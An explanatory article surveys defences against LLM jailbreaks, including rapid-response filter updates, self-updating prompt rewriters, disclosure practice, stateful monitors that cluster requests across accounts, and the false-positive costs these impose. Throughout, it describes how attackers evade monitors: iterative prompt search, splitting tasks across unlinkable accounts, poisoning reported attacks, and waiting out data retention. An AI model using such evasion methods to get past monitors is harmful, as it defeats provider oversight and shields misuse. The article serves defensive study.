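When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That rate does not show whether the remaining cases all involve a few requests or whether an attacker could get any request through by trying enough wordings.

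*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that automated search has beaten strong stateless classifiers, including Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier. Stateless classifiers judge each exchange alone.

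## Blocking a family of variants after seeing a few

Even a strong classifier can fail against an attacker who keeps searching, so developers also plan for successful jailbreaks. If they detect one quickly and block similar variants too, the attacker has to start searching again. It therefore matters how long a jailbreak keeps working, as well as how long it took to find.

### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this strategy on models of the time. They assumed that a developer can recognise a harmful reply only after the user has received it. The developer then takes three steps:

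1. Collect one or more successful examples of each attack strategy.
2. Have a language model write many relatives of each example. The model summarises the strategy, then applies it to a different harmful request.
3. Update the input filter using the examples, their relatives and a set of ordinary harmless prompts.

Suppose the hotel scene gets past the filter, and the developer also forbids help with removing rust. The second step might produce a scene in which a ship's captain teaches a sailor to clean an anchor. After training on hundreds of such scenes, the filter should detect a forbidden request inside a story, whatever the story is about.

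Peng and colleagues used six attack strategies against three models, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. For each strategy, a larger Llama model tried 1,000 times to write similar prompts. The researchers then tested the defence on new prompts that used the same strategies, and on prompts that used unfamiliar, modified versions of them. They compared five ways of using the examples.

| Update method | How it uses the examples | Result |
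|---|---|---|
| Training the filter | Adjusts the filter's weights | Best on both familiar and unfamiliar variants |
| Text patterns | A model writes search patterns that match the examples | Strong on familiar variants, much weaker on unfamiliar ones |
| Embeddings | A simple classifier learns from numerical summaries of the prompts | Also much weaker on unfamiliar variants |
| Examples in the filter's prompt | The filter receives the five most similar known attacks with each new prompt | Held up better on unfamiliar variants than text patterns or embeddings |
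| Protective text | A model writes a reminder that the software adds to the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on unfamiliar variants than on familiar ones |

Training the filter on only one example of each strategy cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on familiar variants and more than 15-fold on unfamiliar ones. If the 15-fold cut applied equally to every request, an attacker using unfamiliar variants would need about 15 times as many attempts. But the cut is an average, so some strategies may still work well, and an attacker needs only one of them. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the update works might design new strategies to evade it.

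The number of generated variants made a large difference. The trained filter let through 12% of attacks across the two test sets with no generated variants, and about 1.3% with the full 1,000 generation attempts per strategy. The attack success rate roughly halved for the text patterns and embeddings, but hardly fell for the protective text. The strength of the generating model mattered less. Going from a model with 8 billion parameters to one with 405 billion cut successful attacks on the trained filter by about 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily as model size increased. The larger model barely helped the other methods.

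Some generated prompts did not make the intended request. One was meant to ask for a weapon but asked for a device to warn a community of emergencies. Labelling such a prompt as harmful in the training data can teach the filter to block innocent requests. All five methods increased refusals of ordinary prompts, though training the filter increased them least. That comparison somewhat favours the trained filter, because its harmless training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts.

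Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, report that Anthropic has since adopted Rapid Response in its "AI Safety Level 3" safeguards.

### Updating the defence during an attack

Rapid Response needs a successful jailbreak to learn from. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defence that learns from failed attempts, so it can adapt before the attacker succeeds. The defence targets attacks that revise a prompt after each refusal.

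A small model rewrites every prompt before the main model receives it. The rewriter first learns to recover the plain request from a jailbreak prompt. It then trains by trial and error, with rewards when the main model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well. During use, the system treats any prompt the main model refuses as harmful, and every five prompts it adjusts the rewriter to make a refusal of similar prompts more likely.

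An attacker who sends fifty versions of the hotel scene could push the rewriter in the same direction fifty times. It might then start turning every hotel story into a forbidden request. To prevent this, Kaneko and colleagues keep a running average of past adjustments. They split each new adjustment g into a part that points the same way as this average, g∥, and a part at right angles to it, g⊥. The rewriter then applies

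g′ = λ · g∥ + g⊥

with λ set to 0.01. If the two parts have sizes 3 and 4, for example, the rewriter applies 0.03 of the repeated direction and all 4 of the new one. The system also retrains on a random sample of earlier harmful and harmless prompts, and penalises the rewriter for moving far from its original weights. Damping the repeated direction contributed most. Without it, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded about 11 percentage points more often, compared with about 1 point more without the earlier prompts.

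Kaneko and colleagues had five automated attacks search for prompts that worked against the defended models. When they tested an attack, they left it out of the rewriter's initial training. On Llama 3 70B, the attacks succeeded 91% to 99% of the time with no defence, 58% to 68% with backtranslation, which infers the request from a draft reply, 45% to 62% with a fixed rewriter, and 30% to 36% with a rewriter that kept learning. Learning during the attack helped considerably, but about a third of the attacks still succeeded, even though most were limited to 100 steps or fewer.

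The rewriter slightly improved replies to harmless prompts, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a reference answer better. Perplexity fell from 6.8 to 5.9 on GPT-4o mini and from 7.4 to 7.0 on Llama 3, while backtranslation raised it to 9.5 and 10.5. A rewriter that was not updated during use did slightly better, at 5.7 and 6.8. The updates added only a few milliseconds of delay on average.

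Refusals of legitimate prompts are the main danger of this design, and perplexity doesn't directly measure them. If the main model wrongly refuses a student's question about phishing, the system treats the question as an attack and learns to refuse it more reliably. The system also doesn't update when a jailbreak gets an answer, so the attacker can keep using it until someone notices.

### Reporting a jailbreak

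Providers look for successful jailbreaks in their own traffic and through their own testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks and planned to keep searching after release. Automatic detection can still miss harmful requests. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that updates itself when prompts look unlike its past data. In a later test by another team, the filter never reacted to two new kinds of misinformation because the requests looked ordinary.

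Outside researchers find some of the jailbreaks that providers miss. Davies describes finding attacks, reporting them to OpenAI and Anthropic, and working with both companies on fixes. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied.

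Researchers without such contacts have a harder time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe several obstacles:

- Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.
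- OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons, but researchers must apply and sign non-disclosure agreements. These can stop them from publishing even after a fix, and may stop them from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness.
- Companies grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and look better if they grade a jailbreak as minor. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, at its sole discretion.
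- Testing for harmful replies can break a provider's terms of use, and legal protections for security researchers may not cover it. A company may also fear that acknowledging a report will create evidence for a future lawsuit.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want agreements to let researchers notify governments and other affected companies. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would grade each report, alert every affected developer at once, and publish how long fixes took. It would be modelled on a coordination centre that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. An existing Anthropic programme already comes close to what they want. It lets anyone report a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable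 5 without a non-disclosure agreement, though it doesn't pay for reports.

Google objects that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Rapid Response supports this claim for filters. Google's objection is stronger for the main model, because updating only the filter leaves that model as willing to answer as before.

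### Patching and retesting

OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, introduces a fix and tests the jailbreak again. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for cybersecurity jailbreaks to decide which reports are urgent. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easy it is to find. The same jailbreak can become less severe as other tools gain similar capabilities. Needing skilled prompting and many retries lowers the effort part of the score, although software can make retries easy.

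Anthropic made its first major patch to Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reported a technique for getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded to the report by restricting exports of the model on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks nearly every use of the technique but also flags legitimate coding and debugging requests more often.

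The value of this patch is debatable. Willison (2026) quotes an interview in which the security expert Katie Moussouris, who had read the White House's report on the jailbreak, called the behaviour "the model working as intended" for defence. Anthropic also considered it routine defensive work, and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. A developer under pressure to close a reported gap can therefore block work it would prefer to allow.

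*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more routine process at Sangfor, which sells a filter for other firms' AI systems. When staff confirm a new jailbreak technique, they collect at least 30 examples. A language model works out the technique's rewriting rules and applies them to plain requests on many subjects, producing about 4,000 new examples. Half of these are harmless requests in the same form. As with Anthropic's classifiers, the harmless examples keep the filter from learning to block every request in that form.

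The software keeps every example that the current filter gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easier ones. Leaving out the easy examples made one updated filter block 8.8% of legitimate requests instead of 1.5%. A new filter then trains on the examples from this and all earlier updates, which keeps it effective against old threats. Its score combines missed attacks and false alarms, and it goes into use only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

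Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language in which the generating models were weak. The table compares Sangfor's original filter with the versions trained for two of the threats.

| Threat | Harmful requests caught, original | Harmful requests caught, updated | Legitimate requests blocked, original | Legitimate requests blocked, updated |
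|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 43% | 99% | 18% | 1.5% |
| Role-play framing | 97% | 98% | 67% | 1.7% |

The original filter already caught almost all harmful role-play, but it also blocked two-thirds of legitimate role-play. Here the update mainly removed false positives. A patch therefore doesn't have to make a filter stricter for ordinary users if its training data include harmless requests in the same form as the attack.

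### Where a patch falls short

Sangfor's results suggest that an update protects against one family of variants but does little against the next. Training on role-play raised the filter's score on a separately published role-play attack from 89 to 98. But the first five updates raised its score on requests disguised in mathematical symbols only from 58 to 69. The sixth update, aimed at that technique, raised it to 97. Ming and colleagues tested the filter on real traffic and published attacks, so the scores don't measure how long an attacker would need to find a way past the updated filter.

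A narrower patch may fit the examples but miss the mechanism behind them, as the text patterns did in Rapid Response. Some defences store the attacks they missed and use them to recognise later ones. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) raised its average detection score to 0.8 this way after 90 attack prompts, but Ming and colleagues argue that stored examples generalise weakly to new variants. *CAITLYN* (2026) tested a related defence against prompt injection. Attackers who could read the defence's rules got 38 of 113 previously blocked attacks past it by rewriting them. One further update caught all 38, but raised the false-positive rate from 0.4% to 2.0%.

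A patch also cannot take back answers an attacker already has. Suppose a provider has a 10% chance of noticing each successful use of a jailbreak. On average, the attacker gets ten answers by the time the provider notices one. If the fix then takes 16 hours and nobody closes the account, software that sends one request a minute can collect 960 more. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend rapid response mainly where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs to use a jailbroken model for a long time. They consider it inadequate on its own if a single reply could cause great harm.

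### Poisoned reports

Attackers can also influence a filter that learns from reported attacks. Huang and colleagues found that poisoned reports making up 1% of the training data could make a filter block up to 100% of a targeted kind of harmless request.

This risk makes full automation less attractive. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a detector trained on one month of data got worse over the next nine months, but that regularly retraining it on its own labels let it keep up with new jailbreaks. That worked because the jailbreaks in the data changed slowly, so the result is weak evidence that retraining would withstand someone who submits misleading examples on purpose. Sangfor deliberately has a person confirm the threat at the start of each update. But a person can read 30 reported examples far more easily than 4,000 generated ones, so the generated data need separate checks.

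Retesting on legitimate traffic can catch the damage, but the overall false-positive rate may barely change. Suppose a poisoned update blocks every harmless question about limescale, and these make up one in 10,000 legitimate prompts. The overall rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, which is easy to miss. Measuring false-positive rates separately for different subjects and formats would make such a change much easier to find before the new filter goes into use.

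## Detecting similar requests across conversations and accounts

Most patches come after a jailbreak has worked, but the search for one can reveal an attacker earlier because it usually involves many similar prompts. A single odd prompt about descaling a kettle is weak evidence against its sender, but forty versions within an hour, most of them blocked, strongly suggest that someone is looking for one that gets through. Unlike a stateless defence, a stateful defence can use this pattern because it also considers earlier requests, either from the same account or from every account.

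### Origins in image classification

Researchers first developed stateful defences for image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can make small changes to a photo of a dog so that the program labels it as something else. An attacker who can't examine the program has to find the right changes by submitting thousands of nearly identical pictures and noting the labels.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting this search rather than the final altered picture. The defence stores each user's recent pictures as lists of numbers, using an encoder trained to give similar-looking pictures similar numbers. It then calculates the average distance between each new picture and the 50 most similar ones from the same user. If the distance is too small, the provider closes the account. The threshold flagged only 0.1% of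 a stream of ordinary pictures.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but they set off averages of 288 and 6,377 detections. The attacker loses an account with each detection, so Chen and colleagues measured the strength of the defence by the number of accounts an attack uses up. The attack with 288 detections took about 14,700 queries, so each account lasted about 51 queries, barely more than the 50 earlier pictures that the check needs. The most effective attack they designed against the defence still set off 97 detections.

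This measure relies on new accounts being hard to get. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) is designed for attackers who have plenty of accounts and, when one is banned, continue the attack from another. It therefore compares each picture with those from all users and rejects every match. For speed, it turns each picture into a fingerprint, a small set of codes that nearly identical pictures mostly share. It detected most attacks within two to six queries, and rejecting the matches cut the attacks' success to zero. The earlier defence cleared its stored history after each detection, so it flagged fewer than 2% of attack queries, and persistent attackers still succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

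Any such defence has to decide how close two queries must be to count as related. If τ is the largest distance that counts, then for any pair of queries

detection rate = P(distance between a query and its altered copy ≤ τ)

false-positive rate = P(distance between two unrelated queries ≤ τ)

Raising τ increases both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper limit on the detection rate for a given false-positive rate, and this limit falls as the attacker's alterations get larger. Images suit this defence because ordinary users rarely send two that are almost identical.

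### Why text is harder

"How do I descale a kettle?" and "What gets limescale out of a kettle?" have few words in common, so a fingerprint based on characters would not match them. A text monitor has to compare meanings, usually with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Comparing requests by meaning creates another problem, because ordinary users often ask for the same things. After a news story about hard water, thousands of people might ask about limescale on the same afternoon. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) note in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that a defence for text must therefore also judge whether a group of similar requests is harmful.

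Accidental matches also become more common as the provider stores more requests. If two unrelated requests have a one-in-a-million chance of looking alike, a new request compared with a million independent earlier ones has a 63% chance of matching at least one. A rule that flagged every match would be useless at that scale.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two encoders to detect attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and send them separately. The researchers trained the first encoder on thousands of such tasks, so that it gives questions from the same task similar numbers even when their subjects differ. On its own, this encoder would also group innocent people who happened to ask about related things. The system therefore uses a second encoder, which measures ordinary similarity of meaning, to avoid treating harmless requests as part of an attack.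 TwinGate detected more than 76% of harmful tasks that were not in its training data, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%, without using account information.

### A monitor that groups conversations

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed a monitor for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. They cite an incident in 2025 in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against thirty targets. The attackers had divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work, and Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. The monitor tries to do the same while requests are still arriving:

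1. A standard monitor, a language model that judges one conversation at a time, gives the new request and its conversation a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers, e.
3. The software compares e with the centre of every existing cluster, or group of similar conversations. If the closest centre is similar enough, the conversation joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly towards it. Otherwise, the conversation starts a new cluster.
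4. The software adds the conversation and its score to the cluster's list of evidence, which it sorts by suspicion after removing duplicates.
5. The request goes to a further check if its own score is fairly high, or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions. For the second condition, at least k earlier conversations must exceed a minimum score, and the k highest scores must add up to more than a set total.
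6. A language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier conversations from the cluster, and allows or refuses it.

Suppose the standard monitor refuses any request that scores 0.8 or more, and that a cluster needs five scores totalling more than 2 to trigger a review. Five versions of the kettle question that each scored 0.45 would pass individually, but their scores would total 2.25, so the next version would go to the model that reads the group. If a hotel trainee asked once and the question also scored 0.45, it would not trigger a review unless it fell into a cluster already under suspicion.

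Using cluster centres reduces the number of comparisons in the third step. If 100,000 earlier conversations fall into 2,000 clusters, each new request needs 2,000 comparisons instead of 100,000. The compute-heavy last step runs rarely, so most requests take hardly any longer than with the standard monitor.

### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 attacks in which one model divided a cybersecurity exercise among several others, none of which received the whole task. They mixed the harmful conversations with either 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones. The standard and stateful monitors used the same language model and safety instructions. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The table compares the two monitors at similar false-positive rates, and then at the same detection rate.

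| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At 100 times the harmful traffic, the stateful monitor caught 85% of attacks, compared with 68% for a standard monitor, and produced less than half as many false positives. At the 99th percentile, it detected an attack after about 25 harmful steps, while the standard monitor took 37. Earlier detection matters because the later steps of these attacks do the most damage.

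The researchers report that the advantage narrows as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the monitors had different false-positive rates in the two settings. A large provider probably handles far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the results are weak evidence of how well a monitor would work on all of its traffic. A provider could instead apply the monitor only to conversations that a filter that needs less compute has already linked to cybersecurity.

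Counting an attack as caught after one refusal is also a lenient test of both monitors, because the attacker may already have useful answers by then and may be able to continue with another part of the task.

### Repeated jailbreaks

Brown's monitor was built for divided tasks, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks. Over two months, six testers made more than 100,000 attacks on successive versions of it, across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. They knew how it worked and could see its suspicion scores and clusters. Some used standard jailbreaks that presented a harmful task as routine programming work, and reused variants of the same jailbreak after switching IDs. The model that read the group therefore received several versions of the jailbreak together.

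The monitor flagged these jailbreaks more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose and then levelled off. This suggests that the improvement came from comparing sessions and not just from giving the model more text.

The testers also found that requests from one attack sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous conversations stayed in the evidence lists too long and caused false positives. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor so that it gathers evidence from several related clusters and shows the final model only the most suspicious conversations. The exercise left open how the monitor would perform against automated searches, because six people working by hand may reuse their ideas more than attack software does.

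Sabolić and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with their own version of the monitor. One model judges each prompt alone. When a cluster reaches five prompts, a second model reads a sample of them, starting with any that the first model blocked. If it judges the group harmful, the cluster stays blocked, and the monitor blocks every later prompt that falls into it. The defence had no information about accounts, and the attacker learned only whether each prompt was blocked.

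The test covered 35 harmful behaviours, including violence, cybercrime and defamation, chosen because they were hard for one of the attacks. Two automated attacks repeatedly revised their prompts, one with up to 250,000 queries per behaviour and the other with 9,600. Against the first model alone, they succeeded on 77% and 80% of the behaviours. Adding the clusters reduced these rates to 0% and 9%. The defence also stopped an attack that sampled random alterations of a prompt.

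The attacks failed because each attack's prompts fell into a few clusters, which the second model soon blocked. After that, it blocked every revision, so the attacker's software could no longer learn which changes helped. Blocking a cluster also leaves the attacker far fewer independent chances to succeed. Suppose each variant has an independent 1% chance of passing the first model, and all the variants fall into three clusters. If the second model always recognises the attack at the fifth prompt in a cluster, the attacker gets four attempts per cluster, or 12 in all, and an 11% chance of success. A thousand attempts against the first model alone would almost certainly succeed.

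Sabolić and colleagues adapted attacks to the defence, and these succeeded on up to 100% of the behaviours. The defence therefore works well against existing attack software but not against someone who designs an attack around it. The researchers still consider stateful classifiers promising and see the weaknesses as open problems.

Two features of the test limit what it can show about a real service. The test counted a prompt as a success if the defence let it through, even if a protected model would not have answered it, which probably overstates the attacker's success. But the runs that measured success included no harmless traffic, and such traffic could have made attack prompts harder to pick out.

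A stateful defence also works only if the attacker uses the provider's own service to search for a working attack. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their defence could not detect attacks prepared entirely elsewhere, and recommended combining it with one that makes the classifier harder to mislead.

### Limiting and banning accounts

A provider that has linked several suspicious requests can also act against the accounts behind them, which lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding before a block. Bans also make each further search more expensive, because the attacker needs new accounts. Hooda and colleagues cite a stateful defence that forced attackers to create as many as 65 accounts to copy one image classifier. At $20 an account, that would cost $1,300, enough to discourage a curious amateur but not a well-funded group.

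Banning an account can help an attacker, since the timing shows roughly which query the defence detected. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before closing the account. The attacker then learns less from each lost account but gets a few more attempts.

The best public evidence that a provider can link accounts on a large scale comes from a different kind of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning, probably to help train another model. The activity had begun by early July. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) puts the number of associated accounts at more than 15,000. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI said in November that it was closing whole networks of such accounts,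 thousands or tens of thousands of accounts a week. It aimed to make extraction slower and more expensive, and to reduce how much material the operators obtained.

Copying a model takes a huge number of queries, which probably makes these networks easier to find than a search for a single jailbreak. The number of closed accounts also doesn't show how many the company missed, or how many belonged to people who weren't involved.

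OpenAI has made it harder to hold many accounts. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), another Chinese report, says that from about 2 November the company limited how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. A few days later, users reported a wave of account closures. Many of the accounts had been shared or resold, but some users said nobody else had used theirs. OpenAI had not explained the closures when the report was published, so any connection with the new limits is a guess. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026), which also calls the reports unverified, adds that some users lost access to their saved chats.

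In an earlier and clearer mistake, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). 机器之心 reports that the company apologised, restored the account after 11 days, and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. Security researchers are especially exposed to such errors because their ordinary work resembles an attack. If a ban covers a whole network, people could also lose their accounts because of the behaviour of a relative who shares their card or a colleague who shares their laboratory computer.

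### When the provider cannot link the accounts

Attackers may also use accounts that share no card, device or other visible feature. Sun, Zhao and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TwinGate, studied this case in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026). They asked what even an ideal monitor could do about a harmful task split into requests that the provider would normally answer.

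Suppose instructions for descaling a kettle are forbidden, and three accounts ask "What dissolves limescale?", "How strong is kitchen vinegar?" and "Is it safe to boil vinegar?" The accounts may belong to one person who is assembling the instructions, or to three strangers. The provider's records are the same in both cases, so a monitor that relies on them has to make the same decision. Using a better language model to interpret the questions wouldn't reveal who is combining the answers.

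Blocking the attacker then means blocking other people too. Suppose ten ordinary users ask the same vinegar question as the attacker, and the provider can't tell the eleven requests apart. To have an even chance of blocking the attacker's request, the provider would have to block about half of them, including about five from ordinary users.

The provider does better if it can recognise ordinary users. If most of them return through established accounts while the attacker uses a new one for each request, the provider can be stricter with new accounts and wrongly block few people. This advantage disappears if ordinary users also arrive through new accounts. Sun and colleagues proved that retries also erode it. A blocked attacker can try again and learns from each decision what gets through, while the provider doesn't learn whether the request it blocked came from an attacker.

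Their experiments used 91 programming tasks that models had refused to do when asked directly. They tested ten monitoring policies, including versions of Brown's monitor and TwinGate, and each one either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many ordinary requests. TwinGate stopped no attacks at the setting that met the researchers' limits on false positives, and other settings blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests. TwinGate's earlier results therefore may not carry over to different traffic.

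The proof applies less directly to mass variation because it assumes that the provider would answer each request for somebody else. A variant of a jailbreak contains the whole forbidden request, so a monitor that detects it can refuse it without information about the sender or their other requests. The difference is smaller for dual-use subjects such as phishing, where a cluster of similar questions is weak evidence of an attack unless the provider knows something about the accounts.

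Sun and colleagues conclude that the provider needs information or limits from outside the text. It could verify identities, charge for access, limit the rate of requests, or rely on an account's reputation. It could also restrict the tools that an unverified user's agent may run. Each measure excludes or slows some legitimate users. Having to use a payment card is an obstacle for a teenager, for example, and an identity check may put off someone with good reasons for staying anonymous.

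### The privacy cost of comparing users

A stateful monitor has to keep a record of users' requests for a while, and many designs compare requests from different users. The image defences could limit what they kept. Chen and colleagues stored short encodings instead of pictures, partly because keeping users' queries longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Blacklight stored codes made by one-way functions, which are impractical to reverse, and Li and colleagues assumed that the provider would delete stored data every day or two.

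These precautions work less well for text. A one-way code of a sentence changes completely when someone rewords it, so it can't link variants. An embedding can link them because it preserves the meaning, but the meaning may be the private part. Someone who obtained the embedding of a question about a medical condition could learn the subject without having the exact words.

A monitor like Brown's needs the text of earlier conversations because a model reads them in the last step. The design affects how many unrelated people have their conversations read. Sabolić and colleagues sample blocked prompts first, then the most recent prompts in the cluster, which could come from anyone who asked about the same subject. Brown and colleagues instead pass on the most suspicious conversations, so the model is less likely to read an ordinary question. A provider could go further and delete the text of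 conversations with low scores, but it would then lose some of the weak evidence that the monitor is meant to add up.

Deleting data sooner protects users but also helps a patient attacker. Chen and colleagues calculated how long an attack would take if an attacker with one account waited for the stored queries to expire whenever the next query would trigger detection. An attack that would otherwise be detected 97 times would take more than a year if the provider kept queries for 100 hours, and about three months if it kept them for a day.

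A provider can remove account names before it compares requests, since neither TwinGate nor the defence tested by Sabolić and colleagues uses them. The text still isn't anonymous, because people often mention names, employers or illnesses in their prompts. Removing account names also prevents the provider from banning anyone, unless it keeps a way to trace a request back to its sender. Account limits can work without access to prompts, but they require data on devices, payments or identity.

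Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as one possible way to limit accounts. A person could use such a credential to prove that they hold only one account without telling the provider who they are. Somebody would still have to check identities before issuing the credentials, and anyone who could not pass the check would be left out.

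## What the defences cost ordinary users in refusals and delay

Every defence against jailbreaks also acts on requests from ordinary users, who outnumber attackers so heavily that even an accurate filter can block more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Many defences also make users wait, and all use computing power.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 90 of the 100.

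| False-positive rate | Legitimate requests blocked | Attacks blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.35% | 3,500 | 90 | 2.5% |
| 3.5% | 35,000 | 90 | 0.3% |

Even at the lowest rate, 85% of the blocks are mistakes. Catching every attack would barely change this, because it would add only ten correct blocks. For at least half the blocks to be correct, the filter could block no more than about one legitimate request in 11,000.

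The share of correct blocks also depends on how many attempts attackers make. If 10,000 of the million requests were variants of a jailbreak, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.35% would be correct in about 72% of its blocks. It would still block about 3,500 legitimate requests, so ordinary users would be no better off. A provider that judged its filter only by the share of correct blocks could mistake a surge of attacks for an improvement in the filter.

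With 100 attacks and a false-positive rate of 0.35%, 39 out of 40 blocked requests are legitimate, so a single block is poor grounds for closing an account.

False positives add up for people who send many requests, and a single one can interrupt a whole task. If blocks were independent, a coding agent that made 50 requests in a session would have a 2.5% chance of being blocked at least once at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a 16% chance at 0.35%, and an 83% chance at 3.5%.

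### Comparing refusal rates

| Defence | Share blocked | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, first generation | 0.38 percentage points more than without them | 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai |
| Constitutional Classifiers, second generation | 0.05% | A month of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Model that judges each prompt alone | 0.35% | Public collections of chatbot prompts |
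| The same model plus clusters of similar prompts | 3.5% | The same collections |
| Monitor that groups agents' conversations | 1.5% to 4.3% | Simulated traffic |
| Judge that rates each prompt several times | 0% to 0.4% | 250 ordinary prompts |
| Erase-and-check | 2% to 3% | Safe test prompts |

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate in a "shadow deployment" in December 2025, a trial in which the system records its decisions without enforcing them. The figure counts every request the system would have refused, including any attacks it correctly caught.

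Stricter settings and different training, rather than a better design, probably account for most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the first-generation design and set it to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. That version refused only 0.073% of production traffic.

The false positive rates of 0.35% and 3.5% are easier to compare, because Sabolić and colleagues tested both defences on the same kinds of prompts in November 2026. Adding clusters made false positives ten times as common. Blocking a whole cluster also blocks any innocent question about limescale that falls into it. Sabolić and colleagues think better instructions for the second model could lower the rate, but left this for later work.

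False-positive rates measured on different traffic can't be ranked directly. The Constitutional Classifiers screen only for help with weapons of mass destruction, while the models in the cluster experiment had to detect everything from violence to defamation, and a filter that covers more subjects has more chances to make mistakes. The units also differ, because Brown and colleagues counted a whole conversation as a false positive if their monitor refused any part of it, which gives a higher figure than counting single requests.

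Small tests can also miss false positives. Armstrong and colleagues' judge blocked none of 250 ordinary prompts when it used Claude, but a filter that wrongly blocks 1.2% of legitimate requests, or 12,000 in a million, would get the same result about 5% of the time. Telling a false-positive rate of 0.05% from one of 0.35% takes thousands of prompts.

A fair comparison of two filters tests both on the same traffic and attacks, and sets their thresholds to give the same false-positive rate before counting the attacks each one misses.

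Developers can limit false refusals when they choose a filter's threshold. Sharma and colleagues searched for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding several limits on false positives. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a test made of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Such tests exaggerate how often ordinary users are refused, because few ordinary requests look so suspicious. Models defended by SENTINEL, for example, refused far more of these lookalikes than of ordinary prompts. The tests are better at showing where the boundary lies between requests a filter allows and requests it blocks.

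### Who gets refused

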